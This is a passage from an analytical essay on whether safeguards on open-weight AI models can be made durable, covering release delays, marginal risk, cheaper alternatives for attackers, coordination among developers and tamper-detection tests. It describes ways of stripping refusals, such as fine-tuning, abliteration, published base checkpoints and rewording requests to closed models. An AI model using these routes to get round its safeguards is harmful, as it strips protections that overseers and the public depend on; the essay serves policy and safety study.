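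But that is an argument for building defences whether or not open-weight models have durable safeguards. The case for the safeguard itself depends on somebody having a funded plan that needs the extra time. Without one, an estimate of the protection period is of very little use in predicting how much harm the safeguard will prevent.

### Waiting before release

A developer can also gain time by keeping the weights private for longer. In a staged release, it first offers the model to a limited group or through its own servers, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues point out that this lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans before the weights are public. Toner favours the existing gap of months or years between the best closed models and their open equivalents for similar reasons.

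For a short delay, postponing the release is hard to beat. It needs no new safeguard, and a richer attacker can't end it just by renting more chips. The main technical risk is that the weights get out early. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Thieves might also steal weights that a company hasn't shared with anyone.

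The disadvantage of withholding the weights is that everyone has to wait. Researchers can't examine them freely, and people who need to run the model on their own machines can't use it at all. After three years, the model may be so outdated that few of these people still want it. A safeguard that blocks only a narrow dangerous subject would give them almost everything else immediately. This is the strongest reason to prefer such a safeguard when the delay must last for years.

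Developers can combine a delay with a safeguard, but waiting reduces the required durability less than one might expect. Suppose a defence will take three years to build and a developer holds back the weights for the first year. Computing still gets cheaper during that year. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, the safeguard must still cost $740,000 to break at today's prices to resist a $10,000 attacker until the end of the third year. Unless the weights are stolen, the wait does guarantee protection for the first year, and it delays thousands of people from starting to look for a cheaper attack. It also gives the developer a year to improve the safeguard, or to discover, while the weights are still private, that it doesn't work.

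## When is the easier alternative the real limit?

An attacker who wants dangerous help usually doesn't care which model it comes from, or whether it comes from a model at all. If breaking a safeguard is harder than getting the same help elsewhere, the attacker will go elsewhere. A developer who considers only how hard the safeguard is to break can therefore greatly overestimate how much good it does.

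### The cheapest route

Let $c$ be the recovery cost and $a$ the cost of the cheapest alternative that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. The effective barrier is whichever is smaller:

$$\min(c, a)$$

Suppose a developer improves a safeguard so that the recovery cost rises from $20 to $20,000, but comparable help is available elsewhere for $500. The barrier rises by

$$\min(\$20{,}000, \$500) - \min(\$20, \$500) = \$500 - \$20 = \$480.$$

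Suppose a developer raises the cost of breaking a safeguard from $20 to $20,000, but attackers can get the same capability another way for $500. They will use the alternative and spend only $480 more than before. A safeguard that cost $500 to break would have done just as well.

How easy an alternative is depends on the money, time and skill it takes and the risk of getting caught, so the easiest one differs from person to person. A trained virologist can find and understand the relevant papers with almost no effort, whereas a novice may need months of study. Besides using papers, people can turn to altered copies of the model that others have posted, unprotected rival models or published base checkpoints.

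### When the alternative is worse

The $480 example assumes that the alternative is as good as the model, which it often isn't. Let $v_m$ be what the model's help is worth to the attacker and $v_a$ what the alternative's help is worth. An attacker who can afford either will break the safeguard if

$$c < a + (v_m - v_a).$$

In words, the attacker will pay the price of the alternative plus whatever the better help is worth.

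Suppose the unlocked model gives an attacker a 10% chance of success and the $500 alternative gives a 6% chance. A fraudster who expects to make $50,000 from success gains $2,000 on average from the extra four percentage points, so a recovery cost above $2,500 is enough to make them switch. Someone who values success at $1 million gains $40,000 and will break any safeguard that costs less than $40,500. The $20,000 safeguard therefore diverts the fraudster but not the second attacker. (Terrorists may not put a dollar value on success, but they too can spend more on a plan that is more likely to work.)

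Even a safeguard that diverts an attacker doesn't prevent all the harm. In this example, it reduces the chance of success from 10% to 6%. When the alternative is worse, the safeguard can prevent more harm but has to be more durable. If the alternative gave a 9.9% chance, a recovery cost slightly above $500 would divert the fraudster but prevent almost no harm. If the alternative were useless, the safeguard could prevent nearly all the harm, but attackers would be willing to pay much more to break it.

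### What the alternatives offer

People can sometimes get a closed model to help by rewording a dangerous request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. This takes hardly any computing power, but the company running the model can see the attempts and close the account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their closed models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can use this service to override a model's safeguards.

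An attacker may not need to trick a closed model into helping with hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that OpenAI's closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in their cybersecurity tests. The tests used competition puzzles and simulated networks, so o3 might have refused more often if asked to attack a real company. But AI companies have trouble telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, because defenders also search software for weaknesses.

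An attacker can also supply the knowledge a model lacks by giving it text to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another AI model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the filtered models could read the abstract, they answered well, as the unfiltered model did.

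This result shows that a filtered model can still read a document it is given, but not that it could combine findings from dozens of papers or notice that a published procedure leaves out a vital step. The attacker also has to find the right document. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably contributes little. Filtering is therefore likely to matter most for knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, and least for anything a short search would turn up.

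A human expert may give better help than any model, but is riskier to approach. In tests Wallace and colleagues ran in 2025, experts were still clearly better than the models at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. But an expert can refuse, ask awkward questions or call the police. For someone planning a biological attack, that risk could matter much more than the expert's fee. A group that already includes a biologist avoids that risk, and may gain little from the model.

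The easiest alternative is ordinary published literature. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from early 2024 which found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The paper also suggests that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. But those studies used much weaker models than today's, and a current model can do more than retrieve facts. For example, it can suggest why a particular experiment failed, which a textbook can't do.

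At the extreme, an attacker could train a model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power to train Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million.

These costs can change after a model's release. If the $500 alternative in the example is a trick that works on a closed model, the company can fix the flaw. If the next cheapest alternative then costs $8,000, the gain from the $20,000 safeguard rises from $480 to $7,980. The developer can't strengthen the safeguard in copies that people have already downloaded, so extra durability that looks wasteful at release may be useful later, though it could also prove worthless if a cheaper alternative appears.

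### Measuring what a release adds

Policymakers use a similar comparison when they assess the marginal risk of releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for this in 2024, when people were arguing about whether open models made biological attacks, hacking and fraud more likely. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
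3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws, because hackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible, because an open model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people without any skill produce them.

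The judgement about security flaws may no longer hold, because open models were far weaker in 2024 than GLM-5.3 is now.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden by the US government's telecommunications agency, took the same general approach. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open weights already in circulation. NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones.

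NTIA's reason for using marginal risk was to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

Developers now use marginal risk in several ways. In a joint framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues recommend basing scrutiny of an open model on how far it is from the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only light measures. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to its competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).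 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers choose different baselines, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who still couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch. They further trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

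They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of general ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it on specialist problems and on using a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from security competitions, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system.

They then compared the results with those of o3, three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and human experts. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most someone could get by tricking the ordinary version.

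| Comparison | Altered gpt-oss in biology | Altered gpt-oss in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Leading open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No experts tested |

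The hacking training made very little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which training on security puzzles didn't fix. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that its testers hadn't reached that level even with their most effective methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models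 could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

OpenAI tested the model with its refusals already removed. If the altered model adds little to what people can already do, it hardly matters how easily they can alter it. A developer who can show that the altered model adds so little doesn't need a durable safeguard for that release.

But the study measured what an attacker would gain, not how much effort each option would take. It compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, whereas a real attacker would have to trick the ordinary version repeatedly and might get worse answers. The comparison could therefore understate the marginal risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI can also restrict or withdraw o3, but not gpt-oss.

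The comparison with open models probably errs in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the special training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models. They also acknowledge that they might not have found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and they used fairly simple tools. OpenAI had an interest in the result, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, took part in some of the biology tests.

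The study also gives a possible reason why filtering didn't seem to work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology datasets OpenAI hadn't cut this way. Halving those datasets still leaves a great deal of biology, so this result is only weak evidence about the stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues used.

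### Each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule allows developers to release any open model that scores no more than 5% above the best one already available. Ten successive releases that each use the full allowance would all comply with the rule, and together they would raise the best score by 63%.

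*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection about open weights. It warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk, and calls comparing a company's new open release with its previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach the High level without any one of them raising risk by much.

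*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The same reasoning could discourage developers from building durable safeguards. If a developer leaves out a safeguard because attackers already have a $500 alternative, its unprotected model may give them a $20 alternative, and the next developer then has even less reason to build a safeguard.

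Tse and colleagues suggest tying scrutiny to the best closed models, but this has a similar weakness. As closed models improve, an open model can become much more capable and still count as "well below" them. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold for release.

### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

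One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers don't use language models. It estimates the likelihood of each part of an attack from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, then estimates how much language models would change that likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for specific crimes, such as a ransomware attack on a small company. If ten models in turn each add a little risk, this baseline shows the large total increase.

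The drawback is that the no-AI baseline becomes more hypothetical every year. Once most criminals use AI, nobody can observe how often they would have succeeded without it. Defences also change. If hospitals have become much harder to hack since the baseline year, a model's abilities may do less damage than the old figures imply. An assessor can keep the no-AI comparison and update the defences, but then has to estimate even more of the baseline.

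A cumulative limit would instead cap the total risk that a series of releases may add. The closest existing proposal is perhaps *CENTRY* (2026), which defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a given period and sets a "risk budget" for the components of a single AI system. To extend that budget to successive releases, somebody would have to keep a shared tally of the risk added by companies in different countries and decide who may use what remains. The first company to release could use most of the budget, which might leave too little for a later company with a safer model.

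Defenders of marginal risk can reply that blocking a redundant model prevents no harm. If ten equally capable models are already available, withholding an eleventh deprives honest users of any advantages it has, while attackers use one of the other ten. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that marginal risk will usually be the better measure where AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but that assessors must state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

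That reply is convincing when a model is redundant, but much weaker when the model is slightly better than anything available, which is the case the objection concerns. A 5% improvement may be too small to detect in a single study, especially when the margin of error is several percentage points, as Wallace and colleagues found on some tests. A series of releases could add up to a large increase even if every assessor honestly reported no measurable change.

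The two measures are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs to know what alternatives exist now, because these determine how much harm the safeguard can prevent. Deciding whether open models in general have become too dangerous requires a fixed standard, such as whether a novice could use an open model to make a known pathogen. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss covered both measures. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They say developers will probably need new approaches to keep releases safe, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

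## Does protecting one model help if others are unprotected?

Protecting one model helps until an unprotected model can do the same dangerous work. Among open-weight models, that has recently taken a few months. After that, attackers can download the unprotected model instead, and the developer of the protected one can't stop them by strengthening its safeguard.

### The least protected model sets the price

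An attacker choosing among open models will use the cheapest one that is good enough, and other developers determine how much the alternatives cost. Suppose model A scores 150 on a test of some dangerous skill, and removing its safeguard costs $20,000. Model B scores 145 and its safeguard costs $50 to remove, while model C scores 140 and has no safeguard. An attacker who needs a score of 140 can use C for free, and one who needs 145 can use B for $50. A's safeguard affects only attackers who need more than 145.

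If model $i$ has capability $q_i$ and recovery cost $c_i$, an attacker who needs capability $q$ faces the lowest recovery cost among the models that are capable enough:

$$b(q) = \min\{\,c_i : q_i \ge q\,\}$$

If B's developer then releases a version that scores 151 and is just as easy to unlock, the cost of getting an unlocked model at A's level drops from $20,000 to $50.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two unusual ways in which people's separate efforts can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. For example, if landowners each build one stretch of an island's sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, as when several laboratories are looking for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

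Protection against misuse is only as strong as the safeguards on the least protected model, at least among models of equal ability. The most successful team determines how much developers know about building safeguards, because every developer can use a method once one team has published it.

People have less reason to free ride under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who skimps on the sea wall floods his own fields too, and his neighbours can't make up for it by building higher, while under the best-shot rule a laboratory can leave the vaccine to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly supported this.

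This suggests that AI developers have some reason to match each other's safeguards but none to exceed the weakest. If they all expect each other to do nothing, it makes sense for each to do nothing. Their reason to match is also weaker than the landowners', because most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people. Each would also prefer that a rival pay for the research.

### Older models, rivals and leaks

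Older open models stay available, so a safeguard on a new model can only withhold from attackers the help that the new model adds. In biology, for example, gpt-oss-120b added little to what older open models offered.

Rival developers keep releasing open models with weak safeguards. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped develop and carry out attacks without objection.

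These models can also be cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Closed models are usually ahead of open ones, but a leak could end a developer's lead sooner than any planned release. Since Meta's first Llama model leaked, no developer can rule this out. After a leak, refusal training would be the main obstacle to misusing the stolen weights.

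### The developer's own base checkpoint

A developer can also weaken its own safeguard by publishing the base checkpoint, which has nearly all of the finished model's knowledge but none of its trained refusals.

The base checkpoint isn't ready to use as an assistant, but people can fine-tune it to follow instructions using harmless examples, which are easy to find. The recovery cost is then the price of a small, ordinary training job, no matter how firmly the finished model refuses. Publishing the base checkpoint also defeats unlearning and TAR if the developer applied them only to the finished model.

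Filtering the pretraining data avoids this problem. The base checkpoint learned from the same filtered text as the finished model, so it lacks the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues regard measures taken this early as uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. An attacker can still try to teach the model that capability, but publishing the base checkpoint gives them little extra help.

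However, the filter has to cover all of pretraining. If a developer filters only the last phase, a checkpoint from before that phase may still contain the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues' small unfiltered model helps researchers measure what filtering does, but publishing an unfiltered version of a leading model would also bypass the filter, by giving attackers an equally capable model without the safeguard on the day of release.

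Filtering means the developer's own staff and approved customers can't use the missing knowledge either. Tse and colleagues describe a possible way around this, in which developers confine chosen capabilities to separate modules during pretraining and leave those modules out of the public release. Researchers have so far shown this to work only at small scale.

A developer who relies on refusal can keep the base model private and release only the finished one. This takes almost no effort, but it inconveniences researchers who study how later training changes a model, and people who prefer to adapt a model not yet trained as an assistant. It also achieves little unless the finished model's refusals are much harder to remove than they are today.

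### How closely open models follow

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, gives an average of about three months for October 2025.

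The gap is somewhat longer for hacking skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the testing used only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

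AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but that doesn't establish a lasting trend. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its own index of hacking skills. The two organisations use different tests, and closed models had made unusually large advances in April. AISI also warns against applying its figures to other capabilities, so the gap in biology may be different.

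These figures show how long a developer would lead if it published a protected model as good as the best closed ones. Most open models start further back, so their lead depends on how soon another open model catches up. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give some idea of how long that takes. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 led open models for 58 days before Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it. Qwen3 led for 129 days, until DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December. DeepSeek-V3.2 led for 57 days before Kimi K2.5 passed it, and by late April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had passed K2.5.

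An attacker needs only an unprotected model as capable as the protected one, and such a model may arrive before any model takes the lead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within about 0.2 points of Qwen3 in early November, almost four weeks before DeepSeek-V3.2 passed Qwen3. The scores also have margins of error of several points, so the exact day one model overtakes another means little.

The leading open model for hacking changed at least as fast. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model AISI had tested when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish at the end of July, outperformed it. By October, GLM-5.3, released in August, topped Epoch AI's ranking. Chinese companies developed all three models.

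### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer releases an open model on 1 January with a safeguard that withholds dangerous biology. The first unprotected equal appears on 1 May. To stop an attacker with $10,000 for those four months, the safeguard must cost the following amount to break on the day of release, using the slower and faster rates of falling costs from the discussion of delays:

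$$\$10{,}000 \times 1.4^{1/3} \approx \$11{,}200 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \$10{,}000 \times 4.2^{1/3} \approx \$16{,}100.$$

A three-year delay required a recovery cost of $27,000 or $740,000. The short lead therefore makes the target much easier to meet, although even $11,200 is 56 times the estimated $200 for the 10,000-step attack on filtered models. The short lead also makes exceeding the target nearly worthless, because this attacker would still get the same help on 1 May even if the developer raised the recovery cost to $740,000.

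How much harm the safeguard prevents depends on when people would have misused the model. If misuse would have been steady over two years, the first four months would account for 17% of it. If misuse would have grown steadily from zero as people learned what the model could do, those months would account for only about 3%. The safeguard might also keep stopping a few people after May, such as an impulsive user who tries whatever model is already on his laptop.

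The benefit is larger if every new leading model has a durable safeguard and the unprotected models stay four months behind. Attackers would then always be limited to models four months behind the leader. But a single unprotected leader would end that delay, and the lead changes several times a year.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and protecting the leading open model would extend that time. Four months is enough for some useful work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser company could respond within four months by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. Getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders would take far longer.

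### Few developers report tampering tests

Developers can't match each other's safeguards if they don't know how durable those safeguards are. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss included any tampering tests, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The reports for six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes mentioned neither.

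Careful selection of training data was more common. Six of the ten language-model reports mentioned it as a safety measure, though some described selecting data for later training rather than pretraining. Alibaba and Google gave it no more than three sentences, and only IBM gave it its own section. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for.

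The survey stopped in October 2025, and developers may do more than they report. Z.ai has since changed its approach. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time, but Anthropic's abliterated version of the model showed that it didn't make the safeguards durable.

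### The argument over acting alone

Critics of unilateral protection argue that it has no benefit, because attackers will use another model, and that it harms honest users, who lose whatever the safeguard blocks. Some of those users will also leave, shifting income and influence over the industry from the most careful company to its less careful rivals. Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards, and that researchers face a risky investment with limited reward because enough effort will defeat any safeguard.

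The number of users a developer would lose depends heavily on the safeguard. The critics' argument is much more persuasive against TAR, which damages general knowledge enough for most customers to notice, than against a filter that affects only specialised biology.

The argument is also more persuasive for hacking, because defenders would lose useful help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, which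 are slow to adopt any defence, but Hugging Face's experience shows that a safeguard against all hacking would also hinder defenders.

The case for protecting one model alone is easiest to make when that model is the most capable available. Attackers then have no equal model to switch to, so the difficulty of misusing that level of capability depends on the leading model's own safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that working safeguards reduce dangerous capability more in larger models, so safeguards on the largest models may keep the most dangerous capability from attackers.

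A second benefit is that other developers can copy a method that works. O'Brien and colleagues showed with a small model that filtering can be cheap. But OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were disappointing, so developers would learn more from a convincing success with a leading model than from another success with a small one. Harrison and Hirshleifer's findings suggest that companies will be tempted to wait for someone else to pay for that experiment. A government or a group of developers could fund it instead.

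A company that protects its model alone could also make a common rule possible. Companies can reasonably object to a law that requires something nobody has managed to do with a large model. That objection would be much weaker after a competitor had released a popular model with a durable safeguard and reported how outsiders had tested it.

Critics are mostly right that protecting a model has little direct effect if the model only matches what is already available. The case for protecting such a model depends on other developers doing the same, which is less likely if the company keeps its methods and test results secret. Protecting a leading model has a direct benefit, but it will probably last only months.

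### Why one defector matters so much

A rule that binds nine out of ten equally capable developers does nothing to stop an attacker who can use the tenth developer's model. The chance that one developer will opt out also discourages the other nine. Suppose a safeguard costs each developer $2 million and saves each one $5 million in lawsuits and lost trust, but only if every developer adopts it. Each developer thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of taking part. With five developers, the probability that all four rivals take part is $0.9^4$, or 66%, so the expected benefit is about $3.3 million, which exceeds the cost. With ten developers, the probability falls to $0.9^9$, or 39%, and the expected benefit is only $1.9 million. Each developer would then rationally skip the safeguard, even though all ten would be better off if they all adopted it.

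Better information can change that decision. If published tests raised each developer's confidence in every rival from 90% to 97%, the chance that all nine would take part would rise to 76%. The expected benefit would be about $3.8 million, and the safeguard would again be worth its cost.

Real developers also differ in ability, which makes an incomplete agreement more useful than the sea wall comparison implies. Suppose the five leading developers all protect their models and the best outsider is ten months behind. Attackers then have to wait ten months for each new level of capability, instead of the two to four months that might separate one leader from the next. The agreement can leave out some developers who can train a model, as long as it includes everyone close to the front.

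An agreement among developers to protect their new models would have little effect at first. Members couldn't withdraw the models they had already published, so attackers could still use them. The benefit would begin when the members' new models became clearly more capable than the old ones, and would grow as long as no outsider caught up.

### Standards, hosting sites and governments

A shared standard could require developers to test for tampering before release and publish the results. The standard would need to specify the attacks, because developers could otherwise choose weak ones. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, although a United Nations scientific panel has called for shared thresholds in general and a Chinese standards committee wants open-source communities to develop common rules. Companies can easily leave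 a voluntary standard, and they have more reason to leave as others join, because a company that leaves will then face fewer competitors for users who dislike the restrictions.

The law can make participation compulsory within one market. According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers of open models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. But attackers can use models that aren't on sale in Europe. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks, but apparently hasn't covered open ones so far.

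Hosting sites could apply a rule to many developers at once. For example, Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could refuse to list a highly capable model until its developer had published tampering tests, or check the identity of people who download it. Tse and colleagues consider these sites one of the main ways left to control a model after its release. But the sites would struggle to enforce such a rule on modified versions. People don't reliably keep the original restrictions when they upload an altered model, and Casper and colleagues say the sites already have trouble finding models that break their existing rules.

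A single site could also host models that the others refuse, and a large developer can distribute its weights from its own servers. A rule that covered only the big sites would therefore mainly stop casual users, and a site that adopted the rule alone might lose uploads to its competitors.

An agreement covering the most advanced models would currently have to include China, because Chinese companies develop the leading open models. It would also have to include American companies, which develop the most capable closed models and could publish their weights at any time. Even then, a company in a third country might eventually catch up, or a thief could publish stolen weights.

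Checking compliance would be easier than in most international agreements because anyone can download an open model and attack it. But a model can't be withdrawn once it is released, so inspectors would need access beforehand, which a company or its government might refuse to give to foreigners. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove it had left certain material out of its training data without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing.

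Developers would most easily agree on safeguards that honest users hardly notice. A company that ignored a shared rule on refusals could win many customers by offering a more permissive model. It would win far fewer by being the only one to leave advanced virology in its training data, so developers have less reason to break a narrow rule on filtering. A filtering rule would also cover their base checkpoints, which a refusal rule would miss unless it addressed them separately.

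## Could detecting tampering do the job instead?

If some developers won't build safeguards that are hard to remove, developers could try to make removal easier to detect. That can work against people who publish, sell or rent out altered models, because others can examine what they offer. It does almost nothing about someone who alters a model privately and never shares it, so it can't replace a durable safeguard against a person secretly planning an attack.

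Preventing an alteration, revealing it and tracing it to a person take different tools, and tracing is by far the hardest.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its model, anyone can check whether their copy is the original. A digital signature also proves that the hash came from the developer, so a fraudster can't pass off a fake model by posting a matching hash next to it.

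Tampering can't remove this evidence, because any change to the file changes its hash. But a mismatch shows only that the file isn't the original. Compressing a model changes the hash just as abliteration does, and many people use compressed copies. Checking hashes can protect a hospital that wants the developer's own model from a tampered one, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the tampered version.

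### Testing for descent

To act against altered copies, a developer or hosting site needs to know which model they came from, and uploaders often don't say. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that fewer than 30% of the more than 1.5 million models on Hugging Face are listed with a parent model. They want researchers to map which public models descend from which, using software to infer the missing links. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a way to do this from the weights alone.

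Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that needs no mark planted in advance. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units, and the random numbers that pretraining starts from influence which unit ends up doing which job. Two models trained separately therefore have similar units in unrelated positions, even if they learned from the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't move them. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then calculates how likely their positions are to line up so well by chance.

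Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since it split from its ancestor.

Rearranging a model's units without changing its answers can defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first works out which units correspond. It also separated the related pairs from the other 141, and it still recognised a model after they had retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. But unlike the first version, it doesn't give an exact probability of a false match. Their tests deliberately treat a model trained on another model's outputs as independent, so they won't detect that kind of copying.

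A match shows that a model descends from the original, but not that anyone removed a safeguard. A version fine-tuned for legal drafting would match just as an abliterated one would, so an inspector also has to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

If a suspect model runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't see its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses the model's replies instead. The researchers gave the same prompts to the suspect, its possible parents and a set of unrelated models, and compared the next token each produced. The test identifies a parent only if the suspect's tokens match that model's significantly more often than they match any other model's.

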